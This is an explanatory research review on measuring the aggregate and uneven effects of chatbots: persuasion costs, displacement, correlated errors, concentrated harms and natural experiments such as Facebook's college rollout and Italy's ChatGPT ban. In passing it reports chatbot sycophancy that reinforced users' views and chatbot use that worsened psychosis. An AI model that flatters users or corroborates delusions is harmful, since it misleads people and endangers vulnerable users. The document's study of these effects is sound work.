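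Two survey experiments with 10,417 people in total compared a chatbot's persuasiveness with that of videos. In the first, a chatbot argued that illegal immigrants should pay the lower fees that state colleges charge local residents. Another group watched a three-minute video of a teacher making the same case, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The chatbot raised support by 0.36 points on a five-point scale and the teacher by 0.35. Five weeks later the effects were 0.21 and 0.20. The second experiment covered three policies and compared a newer model with campaign advertisements lasting 30 to 60 seconds. The chatbot was again no more persuasive than the videos.

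The researchers then estimated what a campaign would have to spend to change one person's mind:

cost per persuaded voter = cost of reaching one person / share of people reached who are persuaded

In the first experiment, both the video and the chatbot raised support by about 5 percentage points after five weeks. But participants were required to watch the video and told to pay attention, unlike someone who sees an ad before a YouTube clip. Chen and colleagues asked 12 academics and campaign professionals how much of the effect would remain outside the experiment, and used the lowest answer, 1%. That reduces the effect to 0.05 points, or one person persuaded for every 2,000 who watch. At 5 cents a view, the cost is $100 per persuaded voter.

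For the chatbot, they paid for real recruitment and assumed that the whole 5-point effect would survive.

| How people came to the chatbot | Cost per conversation | Cost per persuaded voter |
|---|---|---|
| Advertisement on Meta's social networks | $3.68 | $74 |
| The same kind of advertisement with a $1 reward | $2.64 | $53 |
| Paid survey panel | $2.39 | $48 |

The ranking depends on this unequal treatment, as the researchers acknowledge. The median expert thought that 14% of the video's effect would survive. If both methods kept 14%, the advertisement would cost about $7 per persuaded voter and the chatbot between $340 and $530. "Persuaded" here also means only agreeing with a policy, which may not change how someone votes.

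The recruitment figures are probably more useful than the costs. Of 8,253 people who saw the advertisement with the reward, 73 exchanged at least two messages with the chatbot. At that rate, showing it to 130 million Americans would produce about 1.1 million conversations and, with the 5-point effect, about 57,000 persuaded people. Applying the effect to all 130 million would give 6.5 million, more than 100 times as many.

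The simulation relied on a model from late 2024, and chatbots have since become more persuasive. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) tested seven newer models on 19,145 people. On the same immigration question, the models raised support by 20.3 points, compared with 13.5 for a campaign video. Hackenburg and colleagues also found that AI models moved policy opinions 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. If the chatbot's effect after five weeks were 1.5 times as large (20.3/13.5), its estimated cost would fall to between $32 and $49.

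But participants in these newer experiments were also paid to take part, so the results do not show that more people would choose to start a conversation. *For Digital Mass Persuasion, Exposure Matters More Than Persuasiveness* argues that the number of people a message reaches matters more than how persuasive it is. Popular content often reaches tens or hundreds of times as many people as typical content, while the best messages are rarely tens of times as persuasive as average ones.

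Unlike a campaign, a chatbot company already has its users, and it pays nothing to recruit those who raise a political topic themselves. The $48 to $74 figure is therefore a poor guide to how much influence a widely used assistant could have through its ordinary answers.

### What the chatbot replaces

The effect of a conversation also depends on what it displaces. Suppose a million people discuss immigration with a campaign's chatbot, and half of them would otherwise have watched the campaign's video. By the 2026 estimates, the chatbot would persuade 203,000 people, but the video would have persuaded 67,500 anyway, so the chatbot's net effect would be 135,500 people.

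Tappin applies this argument to a study of sycophancy, a chatbot's tendency to flatter or agree with its users. People who discussed a personal conflict with a sycophantic chatbot became more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise than people who used a non-sycophantic one. But in one experiment the researchers had told the comparison chatbot to regard the user as in the wrong. Without a chatbot, many people would have talked to a spouse or friend, who might also have taken their side. The study therefore measured the effect of more flattery rather than the effect of people adopting chatbots.

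In a four-week trial of Therabot, a chatbot for treating mental illness, patients improved more than a control group on a waiting list, but being on a waiting list may itself make people feel worse. The chatbot benefits patients who would otherwise wait for months, but that benefit could disappear for those who would otherwise see a good therapist.

Replacement can also make the total effect worse than a trial suggests. Tappin cites a review in which chatbot users sometimes ended up with less accurate beliefs than people who read material written by scientific experts. A chatbot can teach people who would otherwise read nothing, but it could still leave the public less well informed if it drew enough readers away from better sources.

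The European Union's AI Act prohibits certain manipulative systems that lead people to make harmful decisions they would not otherwise have made, but Tappin points out that neither the Act nor its guidelines explain what "otherwise" means.

### Opposing messages

Rival campaigns can cancel each other out. *The Effect of Television Advertising in United States Elections* (Sides, Vavreck and Warshaw, 2022) analysed elections from 2000 to 2018. It estimated that a campaign gains 0.2 percentage points of the vote for every 1,000 advertisements it runs beyond its opponent's total, according to HowStuffWorks' *Do Campaign TV Ads Really Change Voters' Minds?* At that rate, a campaign that ran an extra 10,000 advertisements would gain 2 points if its opponent added none, but would gain nothing if its opponent also added 10,000.

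The effects of AI persuasion in opposite directions might not fully cancel out. In the second 2026 experiment by Chen and colleagues, each chatbot argued against the participant's existing view. Claude Sonnet 4.5 won over 26.2% of those who had opposed a higher minimum wage or lower college fees, but only 11.8% of those who had supported them. If it talked to 1,000 opponents and 1,000 supporters, 380 people would change sides, and the number of supporters would rise by 144. The researchers don't know whether the model argued better for these policies or their opponents were easier to persuade. The imbalance would affect the total in either case, although the estimates are imprecise and cover only two issues.

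Hackenburg and colleagues also suggest that, even if both campaigns had equal access to the best models, the models' developers could give one side an advantage by deciding which positions the models would argue for.

### Effects on people who never used the chatbot

Interference occurs when one person's exposure changes another person's outcome. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026), participants talked to a chatbot and then discussed the issue with another person. The study reports that those whose chatbot had opposed their views were more likely to change position during the discussion, so the chatbot affected a conversation it took no part in.

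If changed opinions spread, the total effect can exceed the individual effect times the number of users. Suppose that each person who changes their mind changes the minds of 0.2 other people on average, and that those people do the same. Each direct change then leads to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 + …, or 1.25 changes in total. A trial could miss the extra 0.25. If people in the control group talked to chatbot users, the trial would also underestimate the direct effect, because the two groups would become more alike.

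People can also copy how a chatbot argues. Hackenburg and colleagues let 43 elite debaters study the AI that had beaten them. The debaters then wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more factual claims per conversation. Their persuasiveness rose by only 1 point, which could be due to chance, but their new style reached people who had never talked to the AI.

In a market, one person's gain may be another's loss. Suppose 100 people apply for 10 jobs, and a chatbot doubles an applicant's chance when only a few use it. A trial that gave it to five of them would correctly find that their chance rises from 10% to 20%. If all 100 use it, there are still only 10 jobs, so the average chance stays at 10%. The total number of people employed doesn't change, though the chatbot may improve who gets which job.

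### Close elections and landslides

Some outcomes change only when a total crosses a threshold. A one-point shift in the margin toward the losing candidate would reverse an election decided by half a point, but not one decided by 20 points.

A small effect can turn out to matter far more than people expected when it occurred. Before the 2020 US presidential election, Newsday reported that Joe Biden's lead in television advertising might earn him half a point in parts of Pennsylvania and Wisconsin. That seemed unlikely to matter, because polls had him ahead by six and eight points. He won the states by 1.2 and 0.7 points, according to HowStuffWorks. Lynn Vavreck told The New Republic that advertising effects fade quickly, but that even small ones can matter, especially in a close race.

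The probability that a small shift decides an election depends on how close the race is likely to be. Suppose the final margin is normally distributed around the expected margin, with a standard deviation of 4 points. If the race is expected to be a tie, a one-point shift in the margin has about a 10% chance of changing the winner. If the candidate who gains from the shift is expected to lose by 10 points, the chance is about 0.6%.

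Across many elections, the number of changed results is more predictable. If the margins of 1,000 local elections were spread evenly between a 20-point win for one party and a 20-point win for the other, shifting every margin one point toward the same party would change about 25 results. A shift of 0.1 points would change two or three. Local races may be easier to influence, since Sides and colleagues found much larger advertising effects in lower-level elections than in presidential ones.

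### When many people get the same error

Suppose that a million people each ask a chatbot one question a day, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of receiving a harmful error. The expected number of errors is 1,000 a day, whether or not they are related. But the variation around that number depends heavily on ρ, the correlation between any two users' errors:

SD of the total = √(n × p × (1 − p) × [1 + (n − 1) × ρ])

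If each of a million users has a 1 in 1,000 chance of an error each day, the average is 1,000 errors a day. When errors are independent, the standard deviation is about 32, so almost every day has between 900 and 1,100 errors. When the correlation between any two users' errors is 0.01, the standard deviation is about 3,160. A correlation that small matters because it applies to every pair of users, and a million users form about 500 billion pairs.

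When the standard deviation is three times the average, a typical day can look very different from the average. For example, the same total could come from a fault that affects 11,000 people on one day in 11, with no errors on the other ten. A study on an ordinary day would probably find no problem. If the correlation between users' errors on the same day is ρ = 0.01, a million users on one day give about as much information about the long-run error rate as 100 independent users would.

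Errors are likely to be correlated when everyone uses the same model. If one doctor misunderstands a drug, only that doctor's patients are at risk, whereas a false claim a model learned in training can reach anyone who asks about the drug. A faulty update can also reach every user quickly. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) summarises earlier work by Kleinberg and Raghavan, in which institutions that use the same model make perfectly correlated errors. Chatbot answers vary with chance and the wording of the question, so their errors should be less correlated.

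Having several providers does less to prevent shared errors than it might seem. According to *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026), models from different providers choose the same wrong answers more often than chance would predict. Jo (2026) cautions in *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* that "more often than chance" depends on how researchers assume independent models would behave, and on which models and questions they include. For example, unrelated models might all fail a question because it is hard. But the reason models share an error does not affect how many people it misleads on a given day.

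Correlation between errors doesn't change their long-run average number, so it matters most when harm grows faster than the number of errors. Hospitals might cope with 1,000 unnecessary emergency visits a day but not with 11,000 at once. Scattered errors about voting deadlines would affect supporters of both parties, whereas one shared error about a single state's deadline could decide that state's election. But engineers are more likely to notice and fix 11,000 identical errors than scattered ones.

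Shared errors also change who is harmed. *Monoculture Robust Learning* (2026) cites research on matching markets, such as hiring, in which decision-makers use the same algorithm. Sharing an algorithm can help applicants find suitable matches, but it also makes outcomes more variable, most of all for those at high risk. If every employer uses the same software, a candidate it wrongly rejects may have nowhere else to apply.

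### The lesson from radiation

Radiation experts have long had to decide whether to multiply tiny risks by huge populations. The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) publishes recommendations that international bodies use to write safety standards. The recommendations distinguish tissue damage, which follows high doses, from "stochastic effects", mainly cancer, which become more likely as the dose rises.

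ICRP (2007) assumes that cancer risk rises in proportion to dose even at very small doses, which is called the linear no-threshold assumption. The estimated harm is about 5% per sievert, the unit of dose adjusted for biological effect. If the assumption is right, the expected harm is proportional to the collective dose, the sum of everyone's doses. For example, if a billion people each receive a millionth of a sievert, roughly what natural sources deliver in a few hours, the collective dose is 1,000 person-sieverts and the expected harm is about 50 cases.

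ICRP's recommendations accept the linear assumption as a basis for adding doses, but they warn against using trivial individual doses to calculate a number of cancer deaths and against adding up very low doses over long periods. Collective dose is meant for comparing technologies and protective measures, and ICRP (2021) still calls it valuable for that.

These positions are compatible. The 5% is extrapolated from people who received much larger doses, and it already includes a halving of the solid-cancer risk to allow for weaker effects at low doses. Any remaining error in the 5% causes a proportional error in the 50 cases. But if harm is proportional to dose, a design that produces 500 person-sieverts does half the harm of one that produces 1,000, whatever the risk per sievert.

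There are good reasons to apply the warning to AI. As with radiation, many estimates of AI effects come from unusually strong exposure, such as a 14-minute conversation with a model instructed to persuade. Nobody has shown that a passing remark in an ordinary chat has a proportionally smaller effect, and it might have none. The evidence that effects are proportional to exposure is weaker for AI than for radiation, and replacement could reverse the sign of the effect. A figure such as "12,000 extra cases" is the product of two assumptions, but readers can mistake it for a count of actual victims.

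But AI researchers may be able to avoid the extrapolation, because a company can randomly vary a feature for millions of users and measure the effect at their actual level of exposure. Multiplying that result by the number of similar users is much easier to defend, although interference and thresholds can still distort the total. ICRP's warning also concerns doses that are trivial for each individual, whereas a tiny average AI effect may include a large effect on a few people. Even for those trivial doses, ICRP's advice against publishing a death toll does not imply that the toll is zero.

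Multiplying the individual effect by the number of users is therefore safest for comparing two options, as it is with radiation. If one version of a chatbot gives a harmful kind of answer to 10 million people a week and another gives it to 5 million similar people, the second should do about half the direct harm, even if nobody knows how much harm each answer does. That conclusion fails if the 5 million include more of the people such answers hurt most.

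## Who may be harmed when the average effect is close to zero?

The average effect does not show who is harmed. Suppose chatbots make 1% of users lonelier by one standard deviation (SD) and leave everyone else unchanged. The average effect is 0.01 SD, and researchers would need about 157,000 people per group to detect it. If they could identify the vulnerable 1% beforehand and run a trial on only them, the effect would be 1 SD, and they would need 16 people per group.

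Statisticians call effects that differ between people heterogeneous treatment effects. Researchers can rarely identify exactly who is at risk, but even a rough guess helps. If they could narrow the search to a tenth of users that included all the vulnerable ones, the average effect in that tenth would be 0.1 SD, and a trial would need about 1,570 people per group.

### What a trial cannot show about individuals

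A trial of a chatbot compares groups, so it does not show how many individuals the chatbot harmed. Suppose that after a year 10% of the users and 10% of the non-users are depressed. The chatbot may have affected nobody, or it may have made 10% of people depressed and protected a different 10%. The share harmed could be anywhere from 0% to 10%, as long as the chatbot helped as many people as it harmed.

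A larger trial would not help. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, proved that even unlimited data leave a range of possible answers, except in special cases. For an outcome that either happens or does not, let q₀ be the risk without the chatbot and q₁ the risk with it. The share of people harmed is then

at least q₁ − q₀ (or zero, if that is negative), and at most q₁ or 1 − q₀, whichever is smaller

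In the earlier example, an illness affects 10 in 100,000 people without a chatbot and 11 in 100,000 with one. The chatbot therefore harms between 1 and 11 people in 100,000, or between 12,000 and 132,000 of 1.2 billion users. If it harms 132,000, it also protects 120,000 others, so the net effect is still 12,000 extra cases. The range is narrow in absolute terms because the illness is rare and a chatbot cannot have caused more cases than its users had.

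Information about users can narrow the range. Suppose the 10% rate in each group is an average across two halves of the population. The chatbot raises the risk of depression from 6% to 14% in one half and lowers it from 14% to 6% in the other. It must then have harmed at least 8% of the first half, which is 4% of everyone. The upper limit is still 10% of everyone.

### Choosing subgroups in advance

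The most direct method is to name a subgroup, such as people who have had a psychotic episode, before seeing the data, and then test whether the effect on them differs from the effect on everyone else. A significant result in one group and a nonsignificant one in the other does not show that the effects differ, because the second group may be too small for the study to detect an effect.

If a subgroup makes up a share f of the sample, the difference between the effect in the subgroup and the effect in everyone else has a standard error 1/√(f(1 − f)) times that of the overall effect. For two equal halves this is 2, the same doubling that weakened the comparisons in the deactivation experiment. Detecting a difference between the halves that is half as large as the average effect therefore takes 16 times as many people as detecting the average effect itself. If the subgroup is a tenth of the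 sample, even a difference as large as the average effect takes about 11 times as many.

Concentrated harm is easier to find because the difference between vulnerable people and everyone else is large. In the opening example, a general trial with about 1,600 people per group would include 16 vulnerable people in each, enough to detect a 1 SD difference. But the researchers would have to know which trait made people vulnerable and record it at the start.

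Researchers who don't know which users are at risk may test one trait after another. With 20 independent subgroup tests and no real differences, the chance of at least one significant result at the 5% level is 64%. Dividing the significance threshold by 20 corrects for this but nearly doubles the required sample. Li and colleagues point out that an average can hide a harmed subgroup, and that badly designed subgroup analysis gives unreliable answers. Researchers also can't test a trait that nobody has thought of. *Does evidence support the high expectations placed in precision medicine?*, a review of clinical trials, therefore suggests repeating a trial when a promising new trait emerges.

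### Comparing whole distributions

Researchers can also look for uneven effects without knowing who is vulnerable, by comparing the full spread of scores in the two groups. The table shows three ways an average effect of 0.01 SD could arise, assuming scores follow a normal curve and higher scores are worse.

| Who is harmed | Extra people more than 3 SD above the original average, per 100,000 | People per group needed to detect that rise |
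|---|---|---|
| Everyone, by 0.01 SD | 4.5 | 10.6 million |
| 1% of people, by 1 SD | 21 | 500,000 |
| 0.25% of people, by 4 SD | 210 | 8,500 |

Detecting the average effect would take about 160,000 people per group in every row. Looking at extreme scores is therefore much better when harm is rare and severe, and much worse when everyone's score shifts slightly. It is also worse in the middle row, where most of the people harmed end up with ordinary scores.

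Another option is to compare variances. *Estimating heterogeneity of treatment effect in psychiatric clinical trials* describes the problem for antidepressants, whose average benefit is about 2 points on a standard depression scale, below the 3 to 7 points that researchers assume matter to patients. Many people believe that some patients benefit far more. The average would be 2 points whether a quarter of patients gained 8 points and the rest gained nothing, or every patient gained 2.

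*Individual response to antidepressants for depression in adults* explains how the variances could help tell these cases apart. If the drug changes everyone's score by the same amount, scores are as spread out in the treated group as in the placebo group. Suppose the SD is 8 points, so the variance is 64. If a quarter of patients gain 8 points, and these gains are unrelated to how ill they would otherwise have been, the variance rises by 0.25 × 0.75 × 8², or 12. Detecting that rise takes about 1,060 people per group. But if 1% of users lose a full SD, the variance rises by only 1%, and detecting that takes about 320,000 people per group.

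The review of clinical trials argues that a constant effect is the simplest explanation for equal variances, and estimates that roughly 1 in 14 interventions show a notable difference in variance. A constant effect is a reasonable starting assumption, but equal variances do not prove it. If half of a group would have scored 40 without treatment and half 60, and the treatment swapped their scores, everyone would change by 20 points while the average and the variance stayed the same.

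*Causal models and causal modelling in obesity* warns against the related mistake of calling the people who improved in a trial "responders", since some of them would have improved anyway. By the same reasoning, if some people became lonelier during a chatbot trial, the chatbot did not necessarily make them lonelier.

### Predicting effects by type of user

Machine learning can search through many combinations of traits. A model uses traits recorded before the trial to predict each person's outcome with and without the chatbot, and the difference is the predicted effect for people with those traits. A flexible model will also find patterns in random noise, so researchers should train it on some participants and check it on the rest. Among the remaining participants, they could take the tenth with the highest predicted harm and compare the outcomes of those who had the chatbot and those who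 did not.

A model that predicts the chatbot's effect on each type of person can reveal an unsuspected vulnerable group, such as young men who live alone and sleep badly. But in a trial with 10,000 people per group, a type that makes up 1% of participants has only 100 people in each group, enough to detect an effect of about 0.4 SD. Each prediction is also still an average, so the chatbot could harm some people of a given type while helping others. Kallus uses such models to narrow the range of possible harm. When most of the model's predictions are poor, the range is still correct but too wide.

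### Measuring the same person repeatedly

Researchers can estimate the chatbot's effect on one person by switching that person's access on and off in random order. If the chatbot raised someone's weekly loneliness by one standard deviation of their normal weekly variation, detecting this with 80% power would take about 16 weeks with the chatbot and 16 without. *Causal Inference in the Age of Decision Medicine* notes that this approach assumes other influences stay constant over time. Each week's effect must also fade before the next week begins, and the method doesn't work for events that happen only once, such as a first psychotic episode.

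Social media researchers have used a simpler version, in which people choose when to use the product and report their mood many times. In *The effect of social media on well-being differs from adolescent to adolescent* (2020), Beyens, Pouwels and colleagues asked 63 people aged 14 and 15 to answer questions on their phones six times a day for a week. On average, the teenagers felt no better or worse after passive use, meaning looking at other people's posts and messages without replying. But 46% tended to feel better afterwards, 10% tended to feel worse, and 44% showed little or no association.

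The 10% amounts to about six teenagers. Each participant gave about 34 answers, so each person's correlation has a standard error of about 0.17. Beyens and colleagues put the line between "little" and "worse" at a correlation of −0.10, so chance could easily have placed a few people in the wrong category. The variation between teenagers was larger than chance would explain, so some of the differences are probably real. They are still only associations, because a teenager might scroll through posts as a result of already being bored or unhappy.

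Part of the same research group later tested whether these differences last. Pouwels, Beyens and colleagues (2024), in *Changing or stable?*, followed 297 teenagers for two three-week periods about six months apart. The teenagers' average well-being was similar in both periods (a correlation of 0.73), but the association between their social media use and their well-being was not (0.11). Only 3% had a negative association both times. For 51%, the association changed category.

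A Covid lockdown fell between the two periods and may have changed how social media affected people. Measurement error must also explain some of the movement between categories, because the categories were narrow. Either way, a company that identified its vulnerable users once and protected only them would probably be protecting many of the wrong people six months later.

### Emotional use of ChatGPT

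In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), Phang, Lampe and colleagues at OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab studied how unevenly people use a chatbot for emotional purposes. They ran automated classifiers on more than 3 million conversations to find signs such as loneliness, affection or requests for support. They paid particular attention to heavy users of the voice mode, defined as anyone among the top 1,000 by number of voice messages on any day of the study.

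Among about 6,000 of these heavy users, most showed a given sign in fewer than 1% of their conversations, if at all. The top tenth showed it regularly, and a small number showed it in more than half of their conversations. This pattern held for most of the signs, but the team ranked users separately for each one, so those who often sought support may not be the same people who often expressed affection. OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* acknowledges that averages for the whole platform may not show the effects of such concentrated use.

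The study shows that emotional use is concentrated, but not that harm is. People who confide in ChatGPT might be the ones it helps most. Most heavy users' emotional signs stayed level or declined over time, but those of a small group rose, and Phang and colleagues could not tell whether the chatbot or something in those users' lives caused the rise.

### People with mental illness

Doctors' records give more direct evidence of severe harm. In *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting*, Bergson, Vassall and colleagues (2026) searched the records of 215,712 people who had received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center. They found 28 patients (about 1 in 7,700) whose notes described chatbot use that made their psychosis worse. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of these cases and set off symptoms in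 3 people who were previously healthy.

Seventeen of the 28 were having their first psychotic episode, compared with 3 of 17 patients with psychosis whose notes mentioned only harmless chatbot use. If that holds elsewhere, a list of people already diagnosed with psychosis would miss most of those at risk. The 28 did not differ significantly from the 17 in earlier hospital stays, medication or suicide attempts, but the groups were so small that even a large difference, such as 57% against 82% for earlier hospital stays, was not significant.

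The figure of 0.013% probably undercounts such cases, because doctors record chatbot use only if they ask or the patient mentions it. It also doesn't estimate how many cases chatbots caused. A Danish review of psychiatric records, which Aarhus University's *New research* summarises, found 38 patients whose chatbot use seemed to have had negative consequences, most often involving delusions, suicidal thoughts or eating disorders. These studies have no comparison group, so they cannot show how the same patients would have fared without a chatbot. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, a report on a single patient, the doctors considered the chatbot one of several interacting factors and not the main cause.

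Many more patients use chatbots than appear in such records. *Use of Generic Large Language Model Chatbots for Mental Health Issues* (Diel, Weber and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 812 patients at a German psychotherapy clinic and found that 30.1% had consulted a chatbot about their mental health. Of 197 users who answered a question about crises, 121 had turned to a chatbot during one, and 82 of those found it unhelpful. An unhelpful answer in a crisis may be harmful if the person would otherwise have called someone. Users rated their experience with chatbots positively overall, so an average rating would have hidden the problem.

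### Changing the system or protecting a few

Rose's population strategy of changing the system for everyone suits a diffuse harm, while his high-risk strategy suits a concentrated one. Researchers can start to distinguish the two by looking at extreme scores in a large trial. A clear rise in extreme scores alongside a tiny average effect suggests rare, severe harm. Without such a rise, the harm could be spread evenly or fall moderately on a small group, and researchers would need a separate trial of the people they suspect are vulnerable. With 100 people per arm, the 95% confidence interval would extend about 0.28 SD either side of the estimate. A result near zero would rule out an average harm of 1 SD among the people tested, but not one of 0.1 SD, and it would not show whether the system harms a vulnerable group that nobody had thought to test.

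Even when harm is concentrated in a few people, measures aimed at protecting them may not work. Suppose a screening test identifies 90% of the vulnerable 1% and wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1.2 billion users, it would flag about 130 million people, of whom only about 11 million would be vulnerable. That many false flags might be acceptable for a gentle prompt to take a break, but not for locking people out of their accounts. Doctors would have trouble doing the screening instead, because many patients may not mention their chatbot use. In *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health*, a survey of young people in the United States, 63.3% of those who had asked a chatbot for mental health advice had told nobody about it.

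A company can sometimes avoid screening by changing how the chatbot behaves in the rare conversations where users may be harmed. Bergson and colleagues cite simulations in which OpenAI's GPT-4o did particularly badly in long conversations, while the newer GPT-5.2 Instant was more likely to challenge delusional ideas. Every user gets the same model, but the change mostly affects people who express delusions, including those with no diagnosis. The chatbot would still have to recognise a delusion as it develops. *It Is the Journey, Not the Destination*, a 2026 commentary on chatbot safety, describes a minority of users who gradually move towards delusion or a suicidal crisis over days or weeks, rarely with a single turning point. A test that checks one answer at a time could therefore miss the problem.

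## Can rollouts, bans and outages reveal effects on whole populations?

A trial that assigns chatbots to individuals cannot show what happens when a whole country takes them up, because the control group still lives among people who use them. Occasionally a launch schedule, a regulator or a technical fault changes access for one population but not for a similar one. Researchers usually analyse these natural experiments by difference-in-differences, comparing how outcomes change over time in the two populations.

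### Comparing two changes

Suppose a chatbot becomes available in one country but not in its neighbour, and researchers survey loneliness in both countries beforehand and a year later, scoring it from 0 to 100.

| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country with the chatbot | 40 | 43 | +3 |
| Country without it | 36 | 38 | +2 |
| Gap between them | 4 | 5 | +1 |

Loneliness rose by 3 points in the first country and by 2 points next door, where there was no chatbot. The difference between these rises is the chatbot's effect, 1 point. Following only the first country would put the effect at 3 points, and using only the later survey would put it at 5, because that gap includes 4 points that were there before the chatbot arrived.

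With more places and dates, researchers make the same comparison with a regression:

average score in place g at time t = α_g + δ_t + β × D_gt + error

Here α_g is the place's usual level, δ_t is a shift that every place shares at time t, and D_gt is 1 if the place has access and 0 otherwise. In the example, α is 40 for one country and 36 for the other, δ is 2 in the second year, and the effect β is 1. Economists call this a two-way fixed-effects regression because it has one set of terms for places and another for dates.

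The estimate depends on parallel trends, meaning that loneliness in the first country would also have risen by 2 points without the chatbot. Researchers can't observe this, but they can check whether loneliness moved together in the two countries in earlier years. Even if it did, something else could still have pushed them apart in the year of the launch. The estimate also depends on whether the trends are assumed to be parallel in points or in percentages. If loneliness would have risen by the same percentage in both countries, the first would have reached 42.2 without the chatbot, and the effect would be 0.8 points.

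### When places start at different times

Launches often reach different places at different times. The standard regression can then give a badly wrong estimate if the effect grows with time, for example if a chatbot adds 1 point to loneliness in its first year and 4 points by its second, and nothing else changes.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early country (access from year 2) | 40 | 41 | 44 |
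| Late country (access from year 3) | 40 | 40 | 41 |

The chatbot makes people lonelier in every case, by 2 points on average, but the regression estimates the effect as −0.5. That figure is the average of two comparisons. From year 1 to year 2, the early country rises by 1 point more than the late one, which is the true effect in year 2. From year 2 to year 3, the late country gets the chatbot, and the regression uses the early country as its control. But the early country rises by 3 points because its own effect is still growing, so the late country's 1-point rise gives an estimate of 1 − 3 = −2. If the effect had stayed at 1 point, both comparisons would have given 1.

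The economist Andrew Goodman-Bacon showed in 2021 that the regression always averages two-group comparisons of this sort. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021), a survey of the problem, uses the term "forbidden comparisons" for those with already-treated places as controls. These comparisons give some true effects a negative weight. In the example, the early country's 4-point effect is multiplied by −½ in the total. Early adopters are the most likely to receive negative weights, according to *Two-way fixed effects estimators with heterogeneous treatment effects* (2018). The problem is common in practice. In the worked example in *Simple Diagnostics for Two-Way Fixed Effects* (2021), on countries that abolished primary school fees, about 26% of the observations made after abolition had a negative weight.

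Newer methods, including one by Callaway and Sant'Anna, leave out the forbidden comparisons. They estimate an effect for each group of places at each date, using only places still waiting as controls, and then average the results. In the example, they would correctly find the 1-point effect in year 2 but could not estimate the 4-point effect in year 3, because no country is still waiting by then. If chatbots' effects build up slowly, as the effects of advertising did at Pandora, the largest ones may appear only once no comparison group is left.

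### Facebook's arrival at American colleges

*Social Media and Mental Health* (Braghieri, Levy and Makarin, 2022) is the model study of a digital product's rollout. Facebook opened at Harvard in February 2004 and spread from college to college until it opened to the public in September 2006. Until then, students could join only with an email address from a participating college. The study matched launch dates for 775 colleges, collected partly from archived copies of Facebook's front page, to a national survey of students' health. To protect the colleges' privacy, the survey's owner revealed only the semester in which each one gained access, which left four groups of colleges to compare.

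Facebook's arrival raised an index of poor mental health by 0.085 SD (standard error 0.033). The researchers equate this to a rise of 2 percentage points in the share of students with depression, from a baseline of 25%, or about a fifth of the effect of losing a job. The survey did not ask who had a Facebook account, although other data suggest that about 85% of students did at the earliest colleges. The estimate therefore covers everyone at a college, including students who stayed off Facebook while their friends joined. A trial that pays scattered individuals to quit would miss those indirect effects. But one such trial found an effect of 0.09 SD on feeling depressed, close to the college study's 0.07 SD for severe depression. This is consistent with most of the harm coming from students' own use.

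The researchers found no sign that the groups were diverging in the semesters before launch. The newer estimators showed an effect that grew over time, while the ordinary regression showed a flatter one, probably because of the bias described above. Braghieri and colleagues also compared students at the same college in the same survey who had had access for different lengths of time. In early 2006, for example, a final-year student at Harvard had had access for more than three semesters and a first-year student for only one. Students with longer exposure had worse mental health. To test whether Facebook had merely made students more willing to admit to problems, the researchers counted unanswered questions about mental health and found no change.

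Eckles (2023), in *thefacebook and mental health trends*, calls the approach promising but doubts that the trends were parallel. Facebook chose the order of its launches and began with elite universities, whose students already reported worse mental health. The gap between the first and last groups was about as large as the estimated effect. Dropping either group makes the result no longer significant, and dropping the first reduces it to 0.059 SD (standard error 0.040). Eckles accepts that this reduction is not itself significant. He worries that the study mostly compares places like Harvard and Duke with community colleges, and has to assume that distress at both would have risen by the same number of points without Facebook.

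Braghieri and colleagues replied that dropping the first group could make the estimate too low, because those students had the longest exposure and the effect seemed larger for people at higher risk. Eckles sees a higher starting risk as another reason to doubt parallel trends. The comparison within colleges avoids part of this objection, but it assumes that first-year and final-year students would otherwise have differed in the same way at every college.

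The standard error matters as much as the criticism for finding small effects this way. The main analysis used about 360,000 answers and had a standard error of 0.033 SD. Randomly splitting that many people into two groups would have given a standard error of about 0.0033 SD, a tenth as large. Students at one college share its teachers, weather and launch date, so their answers are not independent. With a standard error of 0.033 SD, a study has 80% power only for effects of about 0.09 SD or more. It would have almost no chance of detecting an effect of 0.01 SD, however many students answered.

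From their result, Braghieri and colleagues calculate that Facebook could explain about 24% of the rise in severe depression among students between 2000 and 2019 (2.96 of 12.15 percentage points). This assumes that the effect stayed constant and did not accumulate, and they warn that their own results on length of exposure cast doubt on that.

### Italy's month without ChatGPT

On 31 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority acted against ChatGPT over privacy, and OpenAI blocked users in Italy until 28 April. Two teams used the ban to study programmers on GitHub, a site where people store and share code, and reached nearly opposite conclusions. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) covered over 36,000 users, and *Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) covered 88,022.

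| | Kreitmeir and Raschky | Bonabi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | Four working days before the ban and four after it began | Eight weeks before, four during and four after |
| Comparison countries | Austria, France, Spain | France, Portugal |
| Measure of output | Whether a user did any productive work that day | Number of contributions per week |
| All programmers | No significant change | 6.4% less output during the ban |
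| Less experienced programmers | 8–9% more likely to produce something | Largest loss of output |

The difference in timing may explain much of this. Kreitmeir and Raschky found that novices' gain peaked two days into the ban, and suggest that novices may have worked faster because they were less distracted or no longer struggled with faulty answers. Over four weeks, the loss of help could outweigh these benefits. The novices' gain in output was also only just significant, although a rise in the share of their proposed changes that project owners accepted remained significant after correction for multiple tests. An earlier version of the paper, *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023), described a short-lived disruption followed by a quick recovery.

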